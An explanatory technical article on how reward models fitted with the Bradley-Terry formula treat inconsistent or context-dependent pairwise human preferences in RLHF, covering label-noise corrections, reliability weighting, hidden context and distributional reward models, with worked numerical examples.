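# Incomplete and context-dependent reward models learned from pairwise human preferences

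## What a reward model takes from a pairwise comparison

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. It learns to do this from people's choices between pairs of responses, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot developers use the score as a stand-in for human judgement and train the chatbot to produce responses that score higher. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

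A labeller, the person who says which of two responses is better, may change her choice when she sees the same comparison again, when someone rewords the question, or when she has less time. The reward model still has only one score for each response, so its designers have to decide what the change means. They could handle the same kind of data in four ways: treat the change as error around a single ranking, give each set of circumstances its own ranking, leave two responses unranked where her choices conflict, or build the ranking only from choices that reveal what is good for her.

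### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of responses and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Labellers can often record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Some labelling screens offer five grades with a tie in the middle, while others offer eight and no tie, so labellers must favour one response. Lambert reports that early work at the AI company Anthropic used the eight-grade scale, but that the developers there, like others, reduced the grades to a binary signal before fitting the reward model. This leaves a triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*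 (2026) describes preference datasets in this form and adds that labellers judge under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, which the triple does not record.

To get from triples to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the log odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference of their scores. (The odds are the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the opposite choice; the log odds are the logarithm of that.) Written as a probability, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of responses A and B:

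$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.2 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.4, so the probability that the labeller picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1.4}) \approx 1/1.25$, or about 0.80. Scores of 102.2 and 100.8 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

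Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each triple, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability of the labeller's choice under the current scores. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.22 if she chose A and 1.62 if she chose B. If she chose A in 16 of 20 comparisons, the total penalty for a predicted probability $p$ of choosing A is $-16\log p - 4\log(1-p)$. The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, so $16/p = 4/(1-p)$ and $p = 16/20$. The fitted probability therefore equals the observed share, and the gap between the scores is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39.

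With a single comparison, the observed share is one out of one, so the penalty keeps shrinking as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each response is usually compared only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots. Reward models can still learn from such sparse data because they don't fit a separate score for each response. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to texts with similar features. A single hasty choice can therefore also shift the scores of responses the labeller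 never saw.

The third step trains the language model to earn high scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard objective as the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales the results. The odds of producing A rather than B therefore change by a factor of $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With β set to 1 and a score gap of 1.4, those odds become about four times as high. If the scores are equal, the odds stay the same as in the starting model. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model, but Raheja and Pochhi show that this method's objective still contains the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same questions apply to it.

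Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952, and Thurstone had proposed a close relative in 1927. Sun and colleagues say it was originally used to rank competitors such as sports teams. Christiano and colleagues applied learning from human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, Stiennon and colleagues to summarization in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues to instruction-following with InstructGPT in 2022. Many teams now take comparisons from other AI models because these are cheaper, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. He also calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind.

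### Disagreement between people and within one person

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each response has a fixed true score. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. Across labellers, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a particular bell-shaped curve. A given labeller would always make the same choice, so a probability of 0.80 for a response means that 80% of labellers would pick it. Sun and colleagues add that the same model can also be derived by putting the randomness in the act of comparing.

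When labellers choose A over B 80% of the time, eight in ten might choose A every time, or every labeller might choose A eight times in ten. The fitted score gap is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Where people disagree with one another, developers can fit a separate reward model for each person or group. That doesn't help with a labeller who contradicts herself, because her own reward model would be fitted to the same contradictory choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check that a labeller has a stable preference before personalising a reward model for her. They also warn that some disagreement between people is only apparent. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may be consistent but answering a different question.

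A labeller's ranking can be described with definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds from a single relation, "at least as good as". Response A is better than response B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. If each is at least as good as the other, the labeller is indifferent, judging them equally good. A ranking is complete if, for any two responses, at least one is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

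Scores always produce a complete ranking, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. No pair of scores represents incomparability. The closest a reward model can come is a tie, which already means indifference.

A context is any condition, other than the responses themselves, under which a labeller chooses, such as the wording of the question, the order of the responses, the time available or her purpose. Label noise is variation in recorded choices that carries no information about what the labeller prefers. These definitions leave open whether a choice that shifts with the context counts as noise, and much of the disagreement about reward models is about this question.

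### One labeller, three responses, two contexts

Suppose a tenant asks about getting a deposit back and there are three responses. Response A gives the answer in two sentences. Response B goes through the steps and the exceptions. Response C avoids the question and recommends asking a lawyer. One labeller compares each pair 20 times when she is hurried and 20 times when she is not. In the table, the first number in each cell is how many times she chose the response named first.

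| Pair | Hurried | Unhurried | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 16 to 4 | 4 to 16 | 20 to 20 |
| A against C | 18 to 2 | 14 to 6 | 32 to 8 |
| B against C | 14 to 6 | 18 to 2 | 32 to 8 |

Within each context, one set of scores fits her choices closely. When she is in a hurry, scores of 2.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C predict that she will choose A over B 16.0 times in 20, A over C 18.0 times and B over C 13.8 times, which is very nearly what she did. For her unhurried choices, the same scores fit with A and B swapped (0.8 for A, 2.2 for B and 0 for C). One set can fit all three pairs because the log odds nearly add up. In a hurry, the log odds are 0.85 for B over C and 1.39 for A over B, which sum to 2.24, close to the 2.20 for A over C.

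Pooling the two contexts, as a dataset of triples does, removes the order between A and B. Each wins 20 of the 40 comparisons between them, and each beats C in 32 of 40. Scores of 1.39 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for C match these totals exactly. The 120 choices would give a reward model fitted to them strong evidence against the evasive response but none for or against length.

Real datasets almost never contain this much repetition. When researchers do repeat comparisons, they repeat only a few. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people redid 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. An ordinary labeller would compare A and B once, and the dataset would hold a single triple. Which response it marked as preferred would depend on the kind of day she was having.

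### What an even split could mean

Economists have also found that people often choose differently in situations that look identical, even moments apart. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) lists several possible reasons: a person may be indifferent, unable to compare the options, or trying things out, or may have shifting tastes, wandering attention or a tendency to make mistakes. These reasons could also explain why the labeller chose each option 20 times.

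The labeller may find A and B equally good. The totals are consistent with this, since two equally good responses should do equally well against a third, and both beat C 32 times. Ok and Tserenjigmid have a formal test of whether indifference could explain a person's choices, but they acknowledge that it is easy to pass. The test checks only whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often, so someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 could pass as indifferent between them. Indifference alone also doesn't explain why the labeller strongly favours A when she is in a hurry and B otherwise.

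Perhaps our labeller cannot see the difference that matters. She can hardly fail to notice that B is longer than A, but she could easily miss that one of them misstates the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic case of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, yet anyone can tell the first cup from the last. This is a problem for scores in particular. An even split between each pair of neighbours implies a gap of zero at every step, and so a gap of zero between the first and last cups, but people do not split evenly between those two.

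The labeller may have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two forms of this. A labeller with what survey researchers call a non-attitude has no view and answers only because the task requires it. A labeller who constructs a preference on the spot responds to real considerations, but only to those that are salient at that moment. She might prefer the shorter response on one occasion and the more complete one on the next. Further thought may not help her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some gaps in a ranking close in only one way once the person reflects, some could close in several ways, and some never close, because the person has no common basis for comparing the advantages on either side. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, which ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, would leave A and B unranked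 whatever the cause.

Or she may have two clear preferences: a short answer when she is in a hurry and a thorough one when she is not. The 20–20 split, and the scores a reward model learns from it, would then depend on how often she was in a hurry. If she had made 30 of the 40 comparisons in a hurry and chosen A at the same rate in each situation, A would have won 26 of the 40, and the reward model would have learnt that short answers are better.

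The remaining explanation for the even split is error. If she really prefers B, the 20 times she chose A were mistakes, made because she was in a hurry and skimmed B. If she really prefers A, the 20 times she chose B were mistakes, made because having more time tempted her to reward effort she has no use for. We can't tell from the totals which 20 were mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random mistakes produce an even split only when the two responses have equal scores, so anyone who believes B is better has to assume that her mistakes favor A. Ordinary training doesn't make that assumption. It gives each response one score, receives no information about the context, and treats whatever the scores fail to predict as chance.

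## The view that inconsistent choices are noise around one ranking

There is a good case for treating the changes in a labeller's choices as chance. It starts from the economists' random-utility model, in which a person gives each option a fixed value but, whenever she compares two, adds a fresh random error to each value and picks the higher total. With a suitable distribution of errors, this model yields the Bradley-Terry formula. This derivation places the randomness in the act of comparing.

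A labeller like this has one fixed ranking but still contradicts herself, most often when two responses are close in value. Suppose she picks A over B 75% of the time. The gap between their scores is then the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, a weak but measurable preference. If she makes the comparison twice, she picks A both times with probability 0.75² and B both times with probability 0.25², so she repeats her choice only 62.5% of the time. The 68% agreement in the three-day retest doesn't rule out a fixed ranking, since labellers who pick the response they rank higher 80% of the time would produce exactly that figure (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

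Errors of this kind also average out. If each choice favours the better response 75% of the time, the majority of five choices favours it 90% of the time, and the majority of 21 does so more than 99% of the time. Training a reward model on many similar pairs has much the same effect as repeating one pair, if the errors are independent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption for a crowd, which is that each pair has a true preference probability in the population and each label is a random draw from it. Developers of mainstream reward models often rely on this assumption without noticing.

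There is also a practical argument for a complete ranking. When a tenant asks about a deposit, the chatbot has to produce some response, and the ranking always gives it one to favour. Where the scores are close, the choice should matter little.

Some of the variation is surely error. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) list lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as sources. They define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and they think developers should remove it where a true label exists, as when people count how often the name Susan occurs in a document. They don't think developers should treat disagreement about whether a remark is sexist the same way, because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. Comparing two chatbot responses usually involves both kinds of question, such as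 whether a response misstates the law, which has a true answer, and whether its length is worth the reader's time, which may not have one.

### The tie between A and B

In the tenant example, the pooled choices put A and B both at 1.39 and C at 0. On the noise view, this means the labeller values the short answer and the thorough one equally. Training would then favour both over C and leave the odds between A and B unchanged. If the starting model wrote three thorough answers for every short one, the trained model would too, which does no harm if the two are equally good.

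The tie is only an estimate. Twenty wins in 40 independent comparisons are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%, so she might have a slight preference that is too small to detect with so few comparisons. On this view, the remedy is to collect more of them.

### Flipped labels

Bradley-Terry noise depends on how close two responses are. A labeller who clicks the wrong button makes a different sort of error, which can reverse even an easy choice. Let $p$ be the probability that she means to choose A, and suppose that a share $e$ of all labels come out reversed. A label for A can arise in two ways: she meant A and the label is right, with probability $(1-e)p$, or she meant B and the label is wrong, with probability $e(1-p)$. The observed rate is the sum:

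$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the majority:

$$\text{observed rate} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the observed majority matches the true one. At one half, every pair splits evenly and the labels carry no information. Above one half, the observed ranking is the reverse of the true one.

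Flipped labels shrink the reward gaps. If a rater means to choose A 90% of the time and 20% of her labels are flipped, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. The true gap is 2.20, but a reward model fitted to the labels learns a gap of 1.05. With β at 1, training would multiply the odds of A by less than three instead of by nine. The observed rate could never exceed 80%, so no fitted gap could exceed 1.39, however bad the worse response was. The responses stay in the right order, but the chatbot learns too little from clear cases.

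### Training losses that correct for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. The simplest correction, conservative DPO (a variant of direct preference optimization), softens each label. With a flip rate of 20%, it treats a label for A as 80% of a vote for A and 20% of a vote for B, so training stops pushing the scores apart once the predicted probability reaches 80%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) objects that this penalty does not equal, even on average, the penalty that clean labels would give. It proposes another, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out. If $\ell_A$ is the ordinary penalty for a label favouring A and $\ell_B$ the penalty for one favouring B, a recorded choice of A receives

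$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell_A - e\,\ell_B}{1-2e}$$

With a score gap of 1.4, the ordinary penalty is 0.22 for a label favouring A and 1.62 for a label favouring B. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected penalties are −0.25 and 2.09. If the labeller meant A, the label favours A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the corrected penalty averages 0.22, the same as the ordinary penalty for a clean label. The corrected penalties are further apart than the ordinary ones, so training needs more data to converge. At a flip rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

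Researchers usually test these losses by flipping labels at random in an existing dataset. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the resulting models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. With ordinary DPO, the models trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. Given the true flip rate, the *Provably Robust DPO* correction raised the average win rate across flip rates from 40.7% to 45.3%, while conservative DPO lowered it to 36.8%. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a similar experiment with safety data, in which both corrections slowed the decline but did not stop it.

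The new method in the first of these experiments, which weights labels by their estimated reliability, won between 53% and 55% of the time at every flip rate. Since it beat a model trained on the original labels, the weighting probably does something besides undoing the flips. In both experiments, the researchers introduced the errors at random. The results therefore show that the corrections can help when the noise view is true, but not whether people's own inconsistencies are random.

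Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, say there are no grounds for assuming that errors are independent of what people are labelling. They keep the flip formula but estimate a separate $e$ for each comparison from the lengths of the responses, how predictable they are to a language model, and the gap between their current scores. The penalty is minus the logarithm of $e + (1-2e)p$, where $p$ is now the model's predicted probability of the recorded choice. Labels that the model rates as unlikely therefore shift the scores less than they would in ordinary training. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 10% and $e$ is 20%, the shift is less than a quarter as large. If the estimated $e$ rises above one half, training moves the scores against the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues state that the Bradley-Terry model represents what people intend, and that flips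 come from outside, through distraction or tampering.

### Estimating scores and reliability together

Some labellers are more careful than others, so a developer might estimate a flip rate for each person. But judging the labellers requires the true ranking, which the developer can't find without knowing whom to believe. Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this problem in 1979, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) traces through to current work. Their method starts with a guess about the labellers, estimates the true labels, uses those to re-estimate the labellers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

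*RE-PO* (2025) applies the procedure to language models. Suppose the current model gives A an 80% chance of being the better response, and a labeller picks B. If she has been right 90% of the time, the probability that she is right here is 0.2 × 0.9 divided by (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%. If she has been right only 60% of the time, it is 27%. Training weights her label by this probability, and her new reliability is the average of these probabilities over all her labels.

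*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses several labels per pair and explicitly assumes that each comparison has a latent true preference, though it describes this preference as a statistical summary and not as the one correct answer. Its method estimates how often each labeller reports A, B or a tie for each possible true preference. It discards pairs it infers to be true ties and gives less weight to pairs that divide the labellers. With five equally reliable labellers, a unanimous vote gets a consistency score of 1 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.03, although a further formula keeps any pair's final weight at one half or more. The method would therefore discard a pair like A and B or give it less weight, as though the split meant only that the labellers had provided poor evidence.

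These programs define a labeller's reliability as her agreement with the ranking they are learning. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each score gap by a trust value for the labeller, which is positive if she tends to agree with the scores, near zero if her choices look random, and negative if she tends to choose the opposite. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value gives exactly the same fit, so the choices alone cannot determine which of the two opposite rankings is right. In the paper's simulations, which started with all scores at zero, the majority of labellers determined the direction of the ranking. The method found the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one contrary one, but never with one reliable labeller and three contrary ones.

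Researchers know which simulated labellers are contrary because they programmed them, but a real labeller in the minority may simply want something else. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that one cannot identify the types of labeller in a mixed population from pairwise choices alone. A labeller who changes her mind with the context could also lose influence. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a labeller who chose the opposite only some of the time, her trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, and she lost most of her influence.

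### Stable totals from unstable people

Pooled choices can be very stable. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 students and researchers whether an advertisement should go before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. The labellers compared every pair of positions for 258 conversations, both with the advertisement marked as sponsored and without the mark. Ai and colleagues split the conversations randomly into two halves, fitted a score for each position in each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Across 100 such splits, after a standard correction for the smaller samples, the reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the mark and 0.966 without it.

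These figures describe the correlation between two lists of four numbers. Each half contains 129 comparisons of any two positions, so individual errors largely cancel. If every labeller picked the late position over the end position at random 60% of the time, each would repeat her own choice only 52% of the time, yet the rate in each half would usually fall within about four points of 60%. The totals would be about the same if 60% of the labellers always picked late and 40% always picked end, so the study can't distinguish these cases. Ai and colleagues split the data by conversation, so the same 12 labellers contributed to both halves, and the test never compares a labeller's first answer with a second one.

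Individual judgements were much harder to predict than the totals. A language model that Ai and colleagues trained on the comparisons matched 50.5% of held-out judgements with the mark and 55.8% without it, where the options were one version, the other or a tie. Some of the error may come from the model's weakness. Still, an average can be reproducible even when individual judgements are hard to predict.

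### Correcting labels that the reward model rejects

If inconsistent labels are mistakes, one response is to correct them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLTHF* while preparing data for a method that sends only the hardest comparisons to people. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels in two datasets, HH-RLHF (chatbot conversations) and TL;DR (summaries), and reversed the label wherever the model scored the rejected response higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

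To check the result, they trained one chatbot on the original labels and another on the reversed ones, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each with their shared starting model. The reversals raised the win rate against that model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The TL;DR gain is about as large as the sampling error with 4,000 test prompts. They conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. The HH-RLHF result suggests that the revised data were better for training, at least as judged by another AI model. It doesn't establish which labels were wrong, since more uniform data could also help a chatbot learn.

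Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then used the reversed labels as the ground truth for all their experiments, which is circular. The first reward model learned the dominant pattern in the labels, and the reversals changed the exceptions to fit it. A later reward model that learns the same pattern will score well because it is tested on those revised labels. Their method reached 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF with people labelling only 6% of the data, but that figure measures agreement with the revised labels. They write that a model's ranking contradicts a label either because the pair lacks any feature the model has learned to reward or because it conflicts with stronger patterns elsewhere in the data. Neither reason means that the labeller made a mistake.

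The practice also conflicts with the random-utility model. If labellers pick the better response 75% of the time on average, a perfect reward model will disagree with 25% of their labels, even if every label records exactly what they chose. Those choices are the evidence that the preference is weak. Reversing them raises the rate from 75% to 100%, so the score gap, which should be 1.10, keeps growing for as long as training continues. To find out whether the rejected labels are mistakes, a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as the labellers' answers when asked again.

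### When errors depend on the context

The formula for flipped labels uses one $e$ for every comparison. Suppose the labeller in the tenant example really prefers B and fails to choose it only by error. Her error rate would then be 20% when she has time and 80% when she is in a hurry. But if 80% of all her hurried labels were wrong, she should usually have chosen the evasive response C over A, and she chose A 18 times in 20. The high error rate would therefore have to apply to only one pair. A developer who lets the flip rate vary with both the context and the pair is describing a second ranking as noise.

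Correcting the pooled data doesn't help. The observed rate for A over B is 50%, so solving $0.5 = e + (1-2e)p$ gives $p = 0.5$ for any flip rate $e$ below one half. The separate flip rates of Xu, Ye and colleagues wouldn't solve this either, because $e$ is calculated from features such as the average length of the responses and the size of the difference, which are the same whichever response the labeller picked. Such an estimate can represent someone who makes more mistakes on long texts, but not someone who tends to pick the shorter response when she is busy.

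Chance is a poor explanation for her choices anyway. If the context made no difference, splits as lopsided as 16–4 and 4–16 would turn up about once in 2,800 tries. The example is invented, and whether real labellers' changes have a direction is a matter for experiment. If they do, more data will not average the errors away, and the pooled scores will shift with the mix of contexts:

| Share of comparisons made in a hurry | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
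|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 1.10 | 0 |

In every row, the scores reproduce all three pooled choice rates to within one percentage point. A developer who checked the fit would find no problem, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the same scores more precise.

The advertising study contains a real case. Without the sponsorship mark, labellers preferred the late position to the end (0.352 to 0.281). With the mark, they preferred the end (0.364 to 0.252). Both orders were highly reproducible. Strictly speaking, the mark is part of the responses, but it appears in both versions of a pair, so it acts much like a context. Assuming ties are equally common with and without the mark, these scores imply that a pooled ranking would put late first if more than about 62% of the comparisons lacked the mark, and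 end first otherwise.

A defender of the noise view can reply that developers should collect comparisons from each context in proportion to how often people will use the system there, so that the average is at least the right one. That would require developers to identify and record the contexts that matter, but the argument for treating changes in people's choices between contexts as noise was that developers could safely ignore those changes.

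## The view that each context has its own complete ranking

A developer who has recorded which comparisons the labeller made in a hurry can give the reward model the context as an extra input instead of averaging over it. The score becomes $r(\text{prompt}, \text{response}, \text{context})$. In the tenant example, A scores 1.4 higher than B when she is in a hurry and 1.4 lower when she is not. On this view she hasn't contradicted herself, because what she needed from an answer had changed. The two rankings match 32 of her 40 choices between A and B, while any single ranking matches only 20.

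*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defends the view with a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues think that many judgements about chatbot responses, perhaps most, are not basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the prompt often leaves that out, so the labeller has to guess. They see this as one reason two labellers agree on only about 65% of comparisons.

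### Choices from unrecorded contexts

Most datasets don't record the context. The probability of a choice is then the average of its probabilities within each context:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_c w_c\, P(A \text{ over } B \mid c)$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of comparisons that labellers make in context $c$. If three quarters of our labeller's comparisons are unhurried, the average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.35. If three quarters are hurried, it is 0.65.

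Averaging different people's preferences can give the highest rank to a response that is nobody's favourite. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and trained a model on their choices without recording who made each choice. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

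Suppose the first drinker gives iced, lukewarm and hot coffee scores of 0, −1 and −4, and the second gives the reverse. The first picks iced over lukewarm 73% of the time, but the second does so only 5% of the time, because he scores iced three points lower. The average is 39%, so lukewarm wins 61% of its comparisons with iced and, by symmetry, with hot. The arithmetic would be the same for one person whose tastes reverse between summer and winter. If the café can't find out which drinker has come in, lukewarm is a defensible choice, since its average score is −1 and the others average −2. If the café can find out, it can serve each drinker his favorite and score 0 every time.

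Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text. They simulated one labeller who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, and the language model they trained on the mixed choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either labeller would. They had separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each choice, but the same approach failed to separate the two sentence labellers.

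### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Their term covers the labeller's identity, her instructions, the day of the week and even random error. They proved that, when context is hidden, ordinary training ranks responses by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against every response in the set, with a half for the comparison with itself:

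$$BC(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} P(x \text{ over } y)$$

Maximum likelihood produces this result because it chooses scores for which each response's predicted total wins against all its rivals equal its actual total. A response with more total wins therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each response. Real datasets meet none of these conditions, so training only approximates a Borda count.

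In the example in the table, three responses each have a value in three contexts. The labeller always picks the response that is worth more to her in her current context.

| Share of comparisons | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

X has by far the highest average value, and it beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats Z 90% of the time. The Borda counts are (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 for X, (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60 for Y and 0.33 for Z, so training puts Y first. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for X, 1.17 for Y and 0 for Z, which predict that X beats Y only 46% of the time. Y leads because it beats Z so often. If the labellers had never seen Z, training would have put X first. The order the chatbot learns for two responses can therefore depend on a third.

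Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, recover the order of the average values from choices alone. In their example, one response is always worth 0, and another is worth 3 in half the contexts and −1 in the rest, for an average of 1. If those two values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but the labeller would still pick the second response exactly half the time. This labeller never errs within a context. If she did err, and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, her error rate would show how far apart the two responses' values are in each context, but the developer would need to know which choices came from which context.

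Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it shifts the value of every response by an independent random amount from the same distribution, then under mild conditions the Borda count and the average value rank the responses in the same order. Defenders of the noise view have this case in mind. Hurry doesn't fit it, because hurry raises the value of A and lowers the value of B.

### Learning a range of scores

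The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The other version learns a probability for each of ten possible scores. A wide range is meant to warn the developer that the value of a response depends on something the model can't see.

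They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some labellers were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The prompt often revealed which instruction applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. With the simpler version of the method, this share was 89% for a model trained only on helpfulness choices, 77% for one trained only on harmlessness choices and 53% for one trained on both.

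They also collected 187 pairs in which one chatbot refused a harmful request and another complied after a trick prompt. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32.1% of pairs when they compared mean scores, but in only 13.4% when they ranked each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was still 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking rule, which can only be used when each response has a range of scores.

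The researchers built a hidden context into this experiment. In the tenant example, the method would find nothing unusual, because means of 0.84 for A and B and 0 for C, with the same spread for all three, reproduce the pooled choices exactly. The formula also treats the two scores as independent draws, so it can't represent A gaining value exactly when B loses it.

### When the pair determines what matters

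The responses under comparison can also affect what a person pays attention to. This isn't context in the strict sense, since it comes from the responses themselves, but it produces similar inconsistencies. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two options on the features where they differ most and ignore the rest. The log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

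$$\sum_{f \in S(i,j)} w_f\,(u_{if}-u_{jf})$$

where $u_{if}$ is how much of feature $f$ option $i$ has, $w_f$ is the weight the person gives that feature, and $S(i,j)$ is the set of features that stand out in this pair. If every feature stands out, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with scores built from features.

Suppose three responses have marks for accuracy, brevity and warmth of (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 3). All the weights are 1, so the responses have the same total, but the labeller notices only the largest difference between the two she is comparing. She picks the first over the second for its accuracy, the second over the third for its brevity, and the third over the first for its warmth, each with a probability of 95%. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle of preferences.

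Bower and Balzano describe a study in which people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. For three of the districts, people chose the first over the second every time, the second over the third 67% of the time, and the first over the third only 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they should have chosen the first over the third at least as often as they chose the first over the second.

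Even so, Bower and Balzano assume that there is one true ranking, the one people would give if they considered every feature. They estimate the weights from choices made with limited attention and then rank the options on all the features. On this account, hurry would make our labeller notice length and overlook the exceptions in the law. A developer who accepts that explanation need not give her hurried choices their own ranking. The disagreement is over whether a hurried tenant overlooks something she wants or wants something else.

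### Putting the context in the input

Pitis and colleagues split the reward model's task into working out the context and then scoring the responses in it. They prove that the error in the score gap between two responses is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error of the scores within each context, weighted by the context's probability. The second is the error in the contexts' probabilities, weighted by the size of the predicted score gap in each context.

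Suppose a developer has perfect scores for both of our contexts but thinks tenants are in a hurry half the time, when they are actually in a hurry a quarter of the time. The first part of the bound is zero, and the second is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 1.4, or 0.7. The estimated average gap between A and B is 0 and the true one is −0.7, so the error equals the bound.

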